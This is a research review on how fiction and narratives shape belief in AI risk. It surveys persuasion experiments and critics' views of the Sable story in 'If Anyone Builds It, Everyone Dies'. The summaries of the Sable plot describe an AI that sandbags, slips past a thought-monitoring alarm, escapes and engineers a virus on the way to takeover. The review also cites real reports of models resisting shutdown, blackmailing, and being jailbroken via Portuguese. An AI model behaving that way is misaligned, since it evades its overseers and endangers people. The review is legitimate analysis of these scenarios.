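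In an earlier round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, the average change became positive. The sample was small, but the result suggests that material presented with an argument can reverse its effect. Stories can also be presented with arguments, so researchers have good reason to test them too.

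The table lists these studies alongside the survey by Kestin and Soares. It omits the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues, in which personalised stories made other policy risks feel closer, because that study did not test AI risk.

| Study | Design | Outcome | Fiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 111 AI experts; one of four readings at random | Nine beliefs about AI, and how plausible the reading seemed: no reliable differences | A forecast with a vivid scenario |
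| *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* | 42 people; scenario or none at random | Probability of US–China cooperation: may have risen | Yes, but with no factual argument around it |
| Ward and colleagues | 1,794 people; stories about one victim or many | Concern: slightly higher with one victim | One hypothetical case; the rest from news reports |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 people in three experiments; headlines or none at random | AI's capability to cause catastrophe: up by about a quarter of a point out of five | No |
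| Invented news articles (2024) | About 3,000 people; article or definition only, at random | Expected effects of AI: 0.8 points worse out of seven after the risk article | No story |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 people, before and after articles on severe dangers | AI's effect on society: less positive; loss of control: inconclusive | Not tested |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people choosing among 18 messages | Most compelling: jobs and children; least: existential risk | One story-like sentence |
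| UC Merced | Early date, late date or none at random | Alarm about job losses: no significant difference | No |
| Engagious | Focus groups in two rounds with different scripts | Persuasion: better with a real incident | No, but the second script mentioned science fiction |
| AI Impacts | 500 people in the main poll, before and after an argument | Probability of catastrophe: up 1.3 points | No |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people, before and after a talk and discussion | Probability of catastrophe: up 6.4 points | None described |

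### A talk by one of the book's authors

The Harvard survey is the only one of these studies based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's average estimate rose by about five times the change in AI Impacts' main poll. People chose from seven ranges, and moving up one range in the middle of the scale counts as 20 points, so the rise reflects large steps by a third of the audience.

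Kestin and Soares tested a talk and a discussion. They describe the talk as a summary of the case that advanced AI could cause extinction. Their description doesn't mention the Sable story, so their results are not evidence that the story had an effect. They also had no control group.

Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book it was based on and the paper about its effect, and Kestin moderated the discussion. Their involvement is a reason to look closely at how they interpret the survey answers, though it doesn't make the anonymous answers less accurate, and the two are open about most of the survey's weaknesses. People's average confidence in their estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and those who raised their estimates tended to gain confidence too. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But someone swayed by a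 fluent speaker might also report a higher estimate and more confidence in it, then return to the old estimate a week later.

The audience's average rose even though Kestin also put counterarguments to Soares. In AI Impacts' early poll, counterarguments seem to have turned the average change negative. One likely reason for the difference is that Soares was there to answer, while AI Impacts presented its counterarguments without replies. The audiences were also very different, since the people at Harvard had chosen to attend an evening event about human extinction.

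Kestin and Soares suggest that the two self-described experts who lowered their estimates were better able to appreciate the points Kestin raised, such as that language models might understand human values better because they learn from human writing. Two people are too few to support that explanation. Familiarity with the subject may be enough to explain why the other eight didn't change their estimates, since three quarters of the 32 people who had already heard a great deal about it but did not call themselves experts also gave the same answer twice.

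## Experiments with audiences who start out opposed

Most people who came to hear Soares at Harvard already took AI risk seriously, and none of the self-described experts among them raised their estimate. With a less friendly audience, a story might get past people's resistance or provoke more of it, perhaps depending on why they resist.

### Doubt, distrust and expertise

Some people doubt the claim itself, because they can't see how a computer program could take over the world. Others distrust the source, for example because they suspect company heads of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products. Experts know how engineers train AI models, so they can check a scenario's details. The same story might stop a doubter from arguing, look like manipulation to a distrustful reader, and give an expert more mistakes to find.

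Few researchers have measured these reasons separately. Most sort people by political party or ideology, which is only a rough guide to those reasons. For example, *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes an experiment in which a message about the scientific consensus on climate change increased reactance only among those Republicans and independents who believed that climate change was not happening.

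*Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports that messages about the scientific consensus on vaccines also increased reactance. Reactance was lower among people who trusted scientists and among those who already believed that scientists agreed, so distrust of scientists and doubt about the consensus may both contribute to it. However, the researchers found no evidence that reactance was related to changes in attitudes to vaccination, so a message can evidently irritate people without making them believe it less.

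### A crime drama and a film about Opus Dei

In 2006, Michael Slater, Donna Rouner and Marilee Long published an experiment with two television dramas. As Nera and colleagues describe it, half the participants watched an episode of *Law & Order* that favoured the death penalty, and the other half watched a shortened version of *If These Walls Could Talk 2*, which favoured gay marriage. The *Law & Order* episode increased support for the death penalty, and among its viewers support no longer depended on whether they were liberal or conservative. *If These Walls Could Talk 2* did not increase support for gay marriage. Slater and his colleagues thought this was because gay marriage was such a prominent issue in the United States at the time.

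If average support rises and ideology stops predicting it, the people who were most opposed have probably moved furthest, as we would expect if stories work by suppressing counterarguments. But conservatives who already strongly supported the death penalty could hardly move higher on the scale, which would produce the same pattern even if the drama was equally persuasive to everyone. Because the experiment used only one drama for each cause, it also can't show whether the results differed because of the prominence of gay marriage or something about that particular drama.

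Igartua, Barrios and Piñeiro (2011), in *Persuading people through controversial movies*, report a similar result for *Camino*, a feature film critical of the Catholic organisation Opus Dei. In the film, a family's religious principles interfere with a little girl's cancer treatment. Viewers had more negative opinions of Opus Dei and of religion than a control group, and their opinions depended less on their politics. The control group gave their opinions before watching the film, according to Nera and colleagues' summary of the version Igartua and Barrios published in 2012.

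Opus Dei objected that *Camino* presents fiction as history, leaving viewers convinced they have seen real events. Opus Dei is not neutral and gave no figures. If it is right, *Camino* persuaded people partly by looking like a factual account, which an openly invented AI scenario can't do. The experiments on fiction labels suggest that looking factual may add only a little persuasive power.

Nera and colleagues also point out that many viewers have experience of something like the sick child or strict family in these dramas, but not of an alien conspiracy like the one in the *X-Files* episode they used. Most readers have no experience of superintelligent AI either.

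In their second experiment, Nera and colleagues also asked participants whether they felt the experimenter was trying to influence them. Their answers averaged 1.9 out of 7, and people who disbelieved conspiracy theories scored no higher than believers, although they produced more counterarguments. The disbelievers therefore seem to have argued because they found the episode implausible, not because they felt pressured. But the questions were about the experiment rather than the episode, so the answers might not reflect any irritation with Mulder.

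### Republicans who became absorbed

In *The Power of Being Transported* (2020), Bieniek-Tobasco, Rimal and colleagues tested an episode of the climate documentary series *Years of Living Dangerously* on 624 people in a laboratory and 1,391 online. A control group watched a video about diseases that spread between animals and humans. According to the University of Illinois Chicago's *Bringing people together on climate change*, Democrats started out seeing more risk from climate change than Republicans did and were more confident that they could do something about it. Among the viewers most absorbed in the documentary, these differences disappeared.

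This result may partly reflect who becomes absorbed, which would make it weaker evidence that an absorbing work can win over opponents. For example, if 80 of 100 Democrats and 30 of 100 Republicans already worry about the climate, and only worried people find the documentary absorbing, then everyone in the absorbed group is worried. The parties would not differ within that group even if the film changed nobody's mind.

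The researchers also questioned people before the film, and the most absorbed Republicans saw more risk afterwards than they had before, so the example can't explain the whole result. But Republicans who were open to changing their minds may also have been more willing to become absorbed in the film. Bieniek-Tobasco and colleagues randomly assigned the video, not how absorbed people became in it, so their result has the same weakness as Green and Brock's early results.

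The laboratory sample also included only 56 Republicans, about 9 percent of the total, even before the researchers divided them by video and by absorption. Since the series is a documentary, the result concerns absorption in real events, not the effect of adding fiction to them.

### A fisherman on the radio

In *Personal Stories Can Change Climate Change Beliefs and Attitudes* (2020), Gustafson, Ballew and colleagues tested a real 90-second radio story on people who were more likely to resist it. In the story, Richard Mode, an older sportsman from North Carolina, describes his sadness at what climate change has done to the places where he hunts and fishes. The first experiment included 362 American conservatives, some of whom sorted words instead of hearing the story. The second included 581 conservatives and moderates from six southeastern states, and its control group heard a radio story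 about how fast cheetahs run.

Mode's story changed opinions in the intended direction in both experiments. On an index of beliefs, worry and expected harm, the groups differed by about 0.12 SD in the first experiment and 0.21 SD in the second. Gustafson and colleagues suggest that southerners may have found Mode more similar to themselves or more credible. If so, the choice of narrator would matter for listeners who distrust the usual messengers.

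The story had its largest effects on listeners' ratings of the harm it described. In the first experiment, listeners rated the expected harm to recreational fishing at 4.22 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.78 in the control group. The two groups rated the harm to future generations almost the same. A story about one AI disaster might similarly make readers expect that kind of disaster without changing their view of AI risk in general.

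These listeners were also less sceptical than "conservative" suggests. Even in the first experiment's control group, the average belief that global warming is happening was 4.37 out of 7, slightly towards belief. The researchers also removed people who failed a comprehension check and, in the first experiment, people who did not listen to the end. The story group ended up smaller than the control group in both experiments (167 people against 195, and 266 against 315). If the most hostile listeners were the most likely to stop paying attention, removing them made the story look more persuasive than it was.

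A plain message might have worked just as well. In *Messaging to Reduce Booster Hesitancy among the Fully Vaccinated*, explanations about COVID-19 boosters increased conservatives' willingness to get one and their trust in the science behind the vaccines. Where the effect differed by ideology, it was larger among conservatives than among liberals and moderates, but the difference was statistically significant in only about a quarter of the tests. The effect may be larger among people who start out opposed because they have more room to change their views.

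Another approach is to let a former sceptic tell the story. Krings (2024), in *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations*, describes an experiment in which stories of people changing their minds improved attitudes among adults who had never had a COVID-19 vaccine. The effect depended on how hesitant people were about vaccines in general before they read the message. An AI researcher who used to dismiss the danger could tell a true story like this without inventing a catastrophe.

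### Would sceptics choose the story?

Outside an experiment, sceptics can choose not to read a book. In *Can fictional stories beat the congeniality bias?* (2025), Appel, Gabel and colleagues tested whether people are less likely to avoid an unwelcome story if it is fiction. They expected this because fiction seems less authoritative and therefore less threatening.

In the first experiment, 1,326 people read a short summary of a story about a photographer who meets a refugee. In one version the refugee's journey fascinates her, and in the other she learns that he is a criminal. Appel and colleagues introduced the story as either fiction or journalism, then asked people how much they would like to read it. People with more favourable views of refugees were more interested in reading the sympathetic version (a correlation of 0.46). Calling it fiction rather than journalism made no detectable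 difference to this pattern. Views of refugees did not predict interest in the other version.

A second experiment with 1,316 people, about religious faith, gave the same pattern. Fiction therefore doesn't seem to attract opponents who would avoid a true story with the same message. But both versions were stories, and a summary of fewer than 60 words lacks the appeal of a famous actor or a good trailer, so a feature film about AI might still reach people who would never read a book of arguments.

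### Less resistance, more suspicion

Psychologists expect stories to work on opponents mainly because people absorbed in a story raise fewer objections. In *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, Ratcliff and Sun (2020) combined nine experiments and found that stories provoked 0.21 SD less resistance than other messages. In a separate analysis of 25 studies, people who were more engaged in a story resisted it less, but the correlation was only −0.13, so engagement accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in resistance.

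An author may be able to reduce resistance more easily by changing the wording. *Message effects on psychological reactance* combines 33 studies and reports a correlation of 0.20 between freedom-threatening language and reactance, which is a difference of about 0.4 SD for two groups of equal size. Resistance includes other responses besides reactance, so the two reviews are not strictly comparable. Still, an author worried about putting off sceptics could start by not telling them what they must do. The meta-analyses of persuasion showed that less resistance doesn't guarantee more belief.

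A story can even increase one form of resistance, suspicion of the author's motives. *I Do Not Buy Your Story!* (Krenz, Edinger-Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a large furniture retailer's newsletter described its support for children in Pakistan, as a story for some customers and as plain information for others. Among the 823 customers who completed the survey, those who had read the story suspected the company more strongly of self-interest. They averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.17 for those who had read the plain version, a difference of about 0.17 SD. When Krenz and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,764 customers, the difference was about 0.1 SD.

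The story aroused no extra suspicion when it was about what the retailer did for its own employees. Krenz and colleagues suggest that customers regard charity as a favour, so they feel manipulated when a company seems to use it for advertising. Readers might be similarly suspicious of an AI company that dramatizes the dangers of its own technology, since they could take the warning as a boast about how powerful its products are.

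Krenz and colleagues conclude that storytelling can backfire by reducing customers' loyalty, but the loss they estimated was very small. They calculated it by combining the story's effect on suspicion with the link between suspicion and loyalty, and in the first experiment it came to 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. When they repeated the comparison, the story's other effects on loyalty more than offset the loss. However, these readers had all joined the retailer's loyalty programme, and people who already disliked the company might have reacted more strongly.

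Krenz and colleagues review some earlier experiments that found larger problems. Wang and Shen found that readers judged a health story less credible, and felt more reactance, when it pushed its message hard. Appel found that explicitly warning readers that the author wanted to manipulate them could make a story less persuasive than a plain message. A story about AI risk could have the same problem with people who have already heard that AI warnings are hype.

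Warnings about a source don't necessarily remove its influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 people in which warnings reduced an AI's influence on political opinions by about 48 percent. Similarly, Ashkinaze and colleagues report that in the As-If Machine experiments, writing a personal story with an AI tool made the issue feel closer even to people with unfavourable views of AI.

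Reports of backlash also warrant some caution. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* notes that an apparent backfire can come from participants who guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, or from unreliable measurement, especially when researchers rely on a single question.

### People who know the subject

Expertise could make a story either more or less persuasive. In Green's experiment with the story about a gay man at a fraternity reunion, students who knew a gay person or were familiar with fraternities became more absorbed, and their attitudes moved further towards the story's message. An AI researcher might likewise enjoy recognising life at an AI company in *AI 2027*, but would also notice any technical mistakes that other readers would miss.

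In Ashkinaze and colleagues' second experiment, but not their first, writing a personal story changed policy attitudes even among people more familiar with the issue. But participants counted as more familiar if they rated themselves above 2 on a seven-point scale, a threshold far below expertise.

Field's experiment recruited AI experts, but too few to show how experts respond to a vivid scenario. They are hard to study, partly because few people are experts on advanced AI and many of them have already read the best-known arguments.

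### A gain that hides a loss

An audience's average estimate of AI risk can rise while sceptics' estimates fall, as in the imaginary study described earlier. If a story raises the estimates of 70 percent of an audience by 5 points and lowers those of the other 30 percent by 5, the average rises by 2 points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). If the second group started out lower, the gap between the two groups grows by 10 points.

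The average would also depend on who was in the audience. If the second group made up half the audience, the average would not change, and if they made up 70 percent, it would fall by 2 points. The same story could seem to work at a conference on AI safety and fail at one for machine learning engineers, even though each kind of person reacted the same way at both.

Analysing sceptics separately requires far more participants than most researchers recruit. The table shows how many are needed for 80 percent power (a four-in-five chance of detecting a real effect) at the usual threshold for statistical significance. In each case, only half of the participants read the story.

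| What the researcher wants to detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| An average effect of 0.1 SD | About 3,100 |
| A difference of 0.1 SD between the effects on sceptics and on others, with equal numbers of each | About 12,500 |
| The same difference, with sceptics making up a fifth of the sample | About 19,600 |

The second number is four times the first. Splitting the sample leaves half as many people for estimating each group's effect, which doubles the variance (how much an estimate would vary by chance). Subtracting one effect from the other adds their variances, which doubles it again.

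A stark division between groups is easier to detect. If the standard deviation is 20 points, the groups in the example move 0.25 SD in opposite directions, and about 600 people would be enough to show that they differ. But showing that the smaller group lost belief would take about 500 people from that group, which means a total sample of about 1,700.

Few of the experiments with sceptics had nearly enough participants to detect a small difference. Even Krenz and colleagues' experiment with 5,411 customers had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they found between the two kinds of good deed. When a small study finds a statistically significant difference between groups, it has often overestimated the difference, because only an unusually large estimate would have reached significance.

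A researcher who divides an audience in enough ways will almost certainly find some group that a story seems to put off, if only by chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether several traits, including age, income and how easily people form mental images, changed the effect of writing a personal story. Several seemed to matter, but only familiarity with the issue still did after they corrected for the number of tests.

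A cheaper alternative is to recruit only sceptics, as Gustafson and colleagues recruited only conservatives in their first experiment. About 3,100 people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD in either direction. The experiment would show whether the story puts off the readers its authors most need to persuade, but not whether other readers react differently. The researchers would have to ask about doubts and about trust in the authors separately, since a person can doubt the claim and still trust the people who make it.

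## What critics said of works that mix argument and fiction

Until someone runs such an experiment, published reviews give the most detailed record of how sceptics and others react to fiction inside works about AI. Reviews can reveal reactions that researchers had not thought to ask about, but they can't show how common those reactions are, because reviewers are not a representative sample of any wider audience. Some reviewers acknowledge that other readers may react differently. Collier can't guess whether general readers will find *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* convincing, and the critic who wrote Transformer's *Book Review* concedes that a style that grates on one reader may appeal to others.

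### What happens in the Sable story

In the middle of the book, a company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which has long-term memory, performs better the more machines it runs on, and reasons mostly in long lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic gives it some hard maths problems and leaves it to think for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. In that time, its way of thinking changes so much that an alarm meant to catch dangerous thoughts doesn't go off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem still unsolved when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attention.

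Sable later escapes. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, recounts that Sable releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. In the last of the three chapters, Sable becomes a superintelligence and pushes its technology to the limits of physics, boiling the oceans to cool its machines.

In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself, which would have taken the plot almost straight to superintelligence. They say they held back because they thought readers would find that less plausible. They point out that real events can be harder to believe than fiction. In 2025 the company xAI released a pornographic anime companion and won a US defence contract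 while its chatbot, Grok, was identifying as Adolf Hitler. They doubt that anyone would have accepted this in a story about Galvanic.

On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" because they expect the real future to be full of odd details that would make a story hard to follow. They add that ten or a hundred stories ending in ruin might be more convincing than one, but the book had no room for them.

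However, Yudkowsky and Soares stand by some of the details. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they call the final chapter their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". The story under the heading "One Extinction Scenario" therefore combines a virus they picked from many possible plots with technologies they think a superintelligence could build.

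Nearly all of the book's chapters outside the Sable story open with a parable, such as one about alien birds that care how many stones are in their nests. An experimenter who removed only the Sable story would therefore leave a good deal of fiction in both versions.

### Complaints about the fiction and about the argument

In *The end is nigh*, a review of the book for *The Spectator*, Ball (2025) dismissed the Sable story as "third-rate sci-fi" and compared the parables to a school play about road safety. He also noted that in several of the stories, sceptics scoff at a wiser, more alarmed character shortly before dying horribly. Readers who doubt the danger may suspect that these characters represent people like them, whereas doubters who watched the *X-Files* episode could identify with Scully.

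Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the stories take the place of evidence. The chapter on why an AI would end up with goals its makers never intended contains a dialogue of roughly 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink but, by their account, practically no research on real AI systems. The closest they found was a list in the online appendix of six kinds of incident, including AI models that cheated or resorted to blackmail. They argue that even these incidents look human rather than alien.

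Barnett and his co-authors have a stake in the dispute because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. But anyone can check their word counts. They also object to a choice that Yudkowsky and Soares could have made differently, by putting the incidents in the book and the aliens in the appendix.

When a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk have to rest on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI systems are far more capable. That is a reasonable defence of arguing without much data, but a weaker defence of the parables, because Yudkowsky and Soares could have set out the same logic without characters. The commenter also didn't address Barnett and colleagues' complaint that the stories make the premises hard to find.

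*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* is by a reader with a background in social science and national security who enjoyed the book but often could not tell how literally to take its comparisons. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares use artificial sweeteners to show how evolution can produce creatures that pursue something other than what it selected for. The reviewer pointed out that in a world with too much sugar, sweeteners may help people stay healthy and have children, which is what evolution favours.

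Transformer's critic, who thinks the public needs a warning about AI, found many of the parables effective but wrote that the book's "fantasy-novel flourishes" do "not project competence". This is the clearest complaint about credibility in any of these reviews. The critic thinks this loss of credibility is especially damaging because Yudkowsky and Soares demand drastic policies, including international monitoring of any cluster of more than eight of 2024's best chips.

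Other critics liked the story or accepted it as an illustration. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* describes the Sable scenario as plausible and illustrative. The Argument's reviewer recommends the book to people who doubt that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, which is the point the Sable story illustrates. But this reviewer already believed that it could, and finished the book as uncertain as before about whether developers can give an AI safe goals.

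| Reviewer | Complaint about the fiction | Complaint about the argument | Reviewer's view of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Feeble parables and poor science fiction | No explanation of why safeguards must fail | Unconvinced |
| Barnett and colleagues | Stories in place of evidence | No testable predictions; evolution is a poor guide to AI training | Reject the extinction claim |
| Collier | The plot needs a sudden leap in AI ability | Hardly any defence of such a leap | Seriously worried |
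| Transformer | Flourishes that make the authors seem less competent | Too little on why an AI's goals would lead to extinction | Worried |
| The Argument | None of importance | Two essential premises barely defended | Worried; agrees with about half the book |
| *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* | Distracting parables | Ignores a period when an AI might attack and lose | Went from dismissive to unsure |

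Every reviewer in the table except The Argument's had some complaint about the fiction, whether or not they feared AI, so disbelief in AI risk alone doesn't explain the dislike. But all six also found gaps in the argument. The reviews don't show whether better stories, or none, would have changed their verdicts.

The semi-outsider is the only one of the six who reports a clear change of mind. This reviewer had considered extinction from AI far-fetched and suspected that company executives talked about it to make their products sound impressive. After reading the book, the reviewer was "really just not sure". The reviewer's reasons were that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed sincere, that their proposals would cost technology companies money, and that nobody knows how close AI is to a dangerous threshold. The reviewer didn't cite the stories as a reason. The reviewer thought the book was best when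 it relied on facts, and wanted more true anecdotes from people who clearly know the industry.

However, both the old and new opinions come from a review written after the book, and the soft drink experiment showed that imagining something can distort memories of earlier opinions.

### Looking for the argument in the plot

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the first part of the book makes their case, but several readers searched the Sable story for steps they could not find in that part. One reviewer, a semi-outsider, wanted to know why an AI would care about its own survival and found no general answer. The reviewer therefore inferred from Sable's behaviour that an AI must identify with its weights, the numbers that training produces, and will fight to stop anyone changing them.

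The reviewer found the AI's desperation to preserve its weights reassuring, which Yudkowsky and Soares presumably did not intend. The reviewer reasoned that such an AI might attack early, while it could still lose, and so give humanity a warning.

Collier also read the plot as evidence of what the book assumes. In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to the *Asterisk* review, Collier wrote that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" able and eager to escape. Researchers can't learn to control a danger that appears that suddenly by studying earlier systems, but they may get several chances if AI improves more gradually.

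A defender of the book replied by quoting passages in which earlier AI models had already thought about avoiding retraining, and in which Galvanic's engineers, not Sable, had introduced reasoning in numbers. A third commenter agreed that Collier was wrong about who introduced this reasoning, but thought the objection would still work if corrected, because Sable's thinking does change overnight in a way that defeats the alarm.

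Collier's deeper objection was to how the alarm fails. In the story, Galvanic relies on "clever tricks" that are bound to break once an AI is intelligent enough. Collier called this "a parable, not an argument", because an author who describes the safeguards as shallow and the AI's abilities as deep has already decided which will win.

The defender replied that the story includes real precedents. Beside the scene with the alarm, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, and that in 2024 users were still getting around this training by asking in Portuguese. The reply is fair because the example is real evidence that safeguards can fail in unexpected ways, though not that they always will. But some of the book's evidence is therefore inside its fiction. If the experiments with the Moonstone phone apply here, readers may think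 less carefully about a strong fact placed there, and some may take it for part of the plot.

### A Sable closer to existing AI

The 80,000 Hours film of the Sable story lasts about 40 minutes and also covers the book's main arguments. 80,000 Hours, which makes these films under the name AI in Context, listed eight differences from the original story in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gave simplicity as a reason for seven of the changes and similarity to current AI systems as a reason for six.

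In the film, Sable reasons in tokens, the pieces of text that today's language models process, and runs as many separate copies rather than as one mind spread across hundreds of thousands of chips. It also retrains itself directly, while in the book it fills its thoughts with certain ideas so that Galvanic's own training will reinforce them.

AI in Context says it made the changes to show that more powerful versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough without a major breakthrough, not to criticize the book's realism. Still, the changes remove some of the details Collier objected to, including the new method that lets Sable think so much in one night.

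In the book, Sable thinks in numbers that Galvanic can only partly translate, which helps explain why nobody notices its plans. If a scriptwriter makes the AI more familiar by having it think in words, viewers may wonder why nobody reads them. Yudkowsky and Soares would also say that making a scenario easier to believe doesn't make it more accurate, since they expect the real future to be stranger than either version.

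The film's web page has a section called "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?", where 80,000 Hours lists sources for particular elements of the plot, such as AI models that resist shutdown or seem to realise that someone is testing them. It also links to criticism of the book, including the essay by Barnett and colleagues. These notes are much closer to the specific warnings that helped the history students than a general statement that the story is fiction would be. The list of changes is less useful because it compares one invented story with another. Viewers learn from it that the book's Sable has a better memory, but not whether any real AI has a memory like that.

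### *The Social Dilemma*

Jeff Orlowski's film about social media, released on Netflix in 2020, cuts between interviews with former technology insiders and scenes of a fictional family. Vincent Kartheiser plays the algorithms that decide what the family's teenage son sees, as three nearly identical men who discuss how to keep him looking at his phone.

The case for such scenes is that a camera can't film an algorithm at work. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Awareness in Action*, the collaborators set out to make a docudrama that would reveal "invisible forces". The center worked with Orlowski on the film, and its co-founder, Tristan Harris, is one of the main interviewees.

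In *‘The Social Dilemma’ Is a Half-Missed Opportunity*, Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, admired the film's interviews but thought the acted scenes contradicted them. The experts explain that algorithms don't make decisions the way people do and can do harm without anyone intending it, but the acted scenes portray the software as three scheming men. Raicu worried that some viewers might not realise the men represented software, and advised people to ignore the actors and concentrate on the experts.

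This objection is more serious than a complaint about bad acting, because a well-acted scene could mislead viewers even more. When an interviewer put a similar criticism to Harris, he said he could see the point but was a subject of the film, not its director. Like Harris, other experts who appear in such works may have to answer for scenes they didn't write.

Raicu also objected to the editing of the interviews. Near the beginning, the film shows several insiders hesitating when asked what the problem is, as though they had no answer, although they have plenty to say later. So the acted scenes were not the only reason viewers might feel manipulated.

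*Review of The Social Dilemma* (2020), a blog post, calls the acted scenes "forced and cheesy" and says more detail about the problem and its solutions would have been better. The interviews still persuaded the reviewer that companies manipulate their users more deliberately than the reviewer had thought. So for at least one viewer, weak drama did not discredit the experts who appeared alongside it, probably in part because the reviewer already knew and accepted much of what they said.

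Reason's critic wrote that the acted scenes in *The Social Dilemma* made *Reefer Madness*, a notoriously crude film about the dangers of marijuana, look subtle. But the critic also rejected the film's claims, thought the interviews were little better, and called the whole film a moral panic. Cutting the scenes with the fictional family would probably not have changed that judgement.

The Center for Humane Technology reports that the film has reached more than 100 million viewers in 190 countries and won two Emmy Awards. The center also says that the attorneys general of 42 US states cited the film as a catalyst when they sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in 2023.

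Audience figures don't show how many people changed their minds, since many viewers may have already distrusted social media or watched only because they were stuck at home during the pandemic. The lawsuit is better evidence of influence, although it comes from an organisation with an interest in the film's success. Even if the film helped bring about the lawsuit, the interviews could have been responsible rather than the fictional scenes.

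The acted scenes might also have increased the audience while making the film less convincing. To take invented figures, if a version with only interviews had reached 20 million people and persuaded 10 percent, it would have persuaded 2 million. If the version with actors reached 100 million and persuaded 4 percent, it would have persuaded 4 million. Critics could then be right that the scenes weakened the film, and the film-makers could still be right to include them. This calculation leaves out anyone whom the scenes made more sceptical.

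### Which objections an experiment could test

The critics' objection to implausible detail is the easiest to test, because AI in Context has already worked out most of the changes needed to the story. Researchers could write two equally long versions of the Sable story, one with the book's technology and one with an AI more like current models, and randomly assign readers to one of them. They would then ask readers how likely they consider the story's events, how likely they consider extinction by any route, and how much they trust the authors. Collier's objections suggest the second version would do better, particularly with readers who know the field.

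*The Social Dilemma* is well suited to a test of clumsy drama, because an editor could cut the acted family scenes and still have a documentary. One group would watch the full film, another only the interviews, and a third the interviews with extra expert material in place of the acted scenes. If the first group trusted the experts less than the third did, the drama would have made the experts less credible. To find out whether the cause was the quality of the acting or the use of actors at all, researchers would have to refilm the same scenes with a better script and cast.

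To test for manipulation, researchers could rewrite the parables that annoyed Ball so that the sceptic raises good objections and survives, then ask readers whether they felt the authors were pushing them towards a conclusion. If Ball's reaction is typical of sceptics, sceptical readers should notice the difference most.

Critics complain that Yudkowsky and Soares use invention in place of evidence. A survey of readers can't settle whether the two writers offer enough evidence, but an experiment could show whether readers mistake a story for evidence. One group would read a chapter with its parable, and another would read the same chapter with a plain explanation of equal length instead. Both would then list the evidence in the chapter and rate its strength. If the parable led readers to rate the same evidence as stronger, Barnett and colleagues would have good reason to object to the form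 as well as the argument. If it led them to rate the evidence as weaker, the parable would be hurting the case Yudkowsky and Soares make with the evidence they do have.
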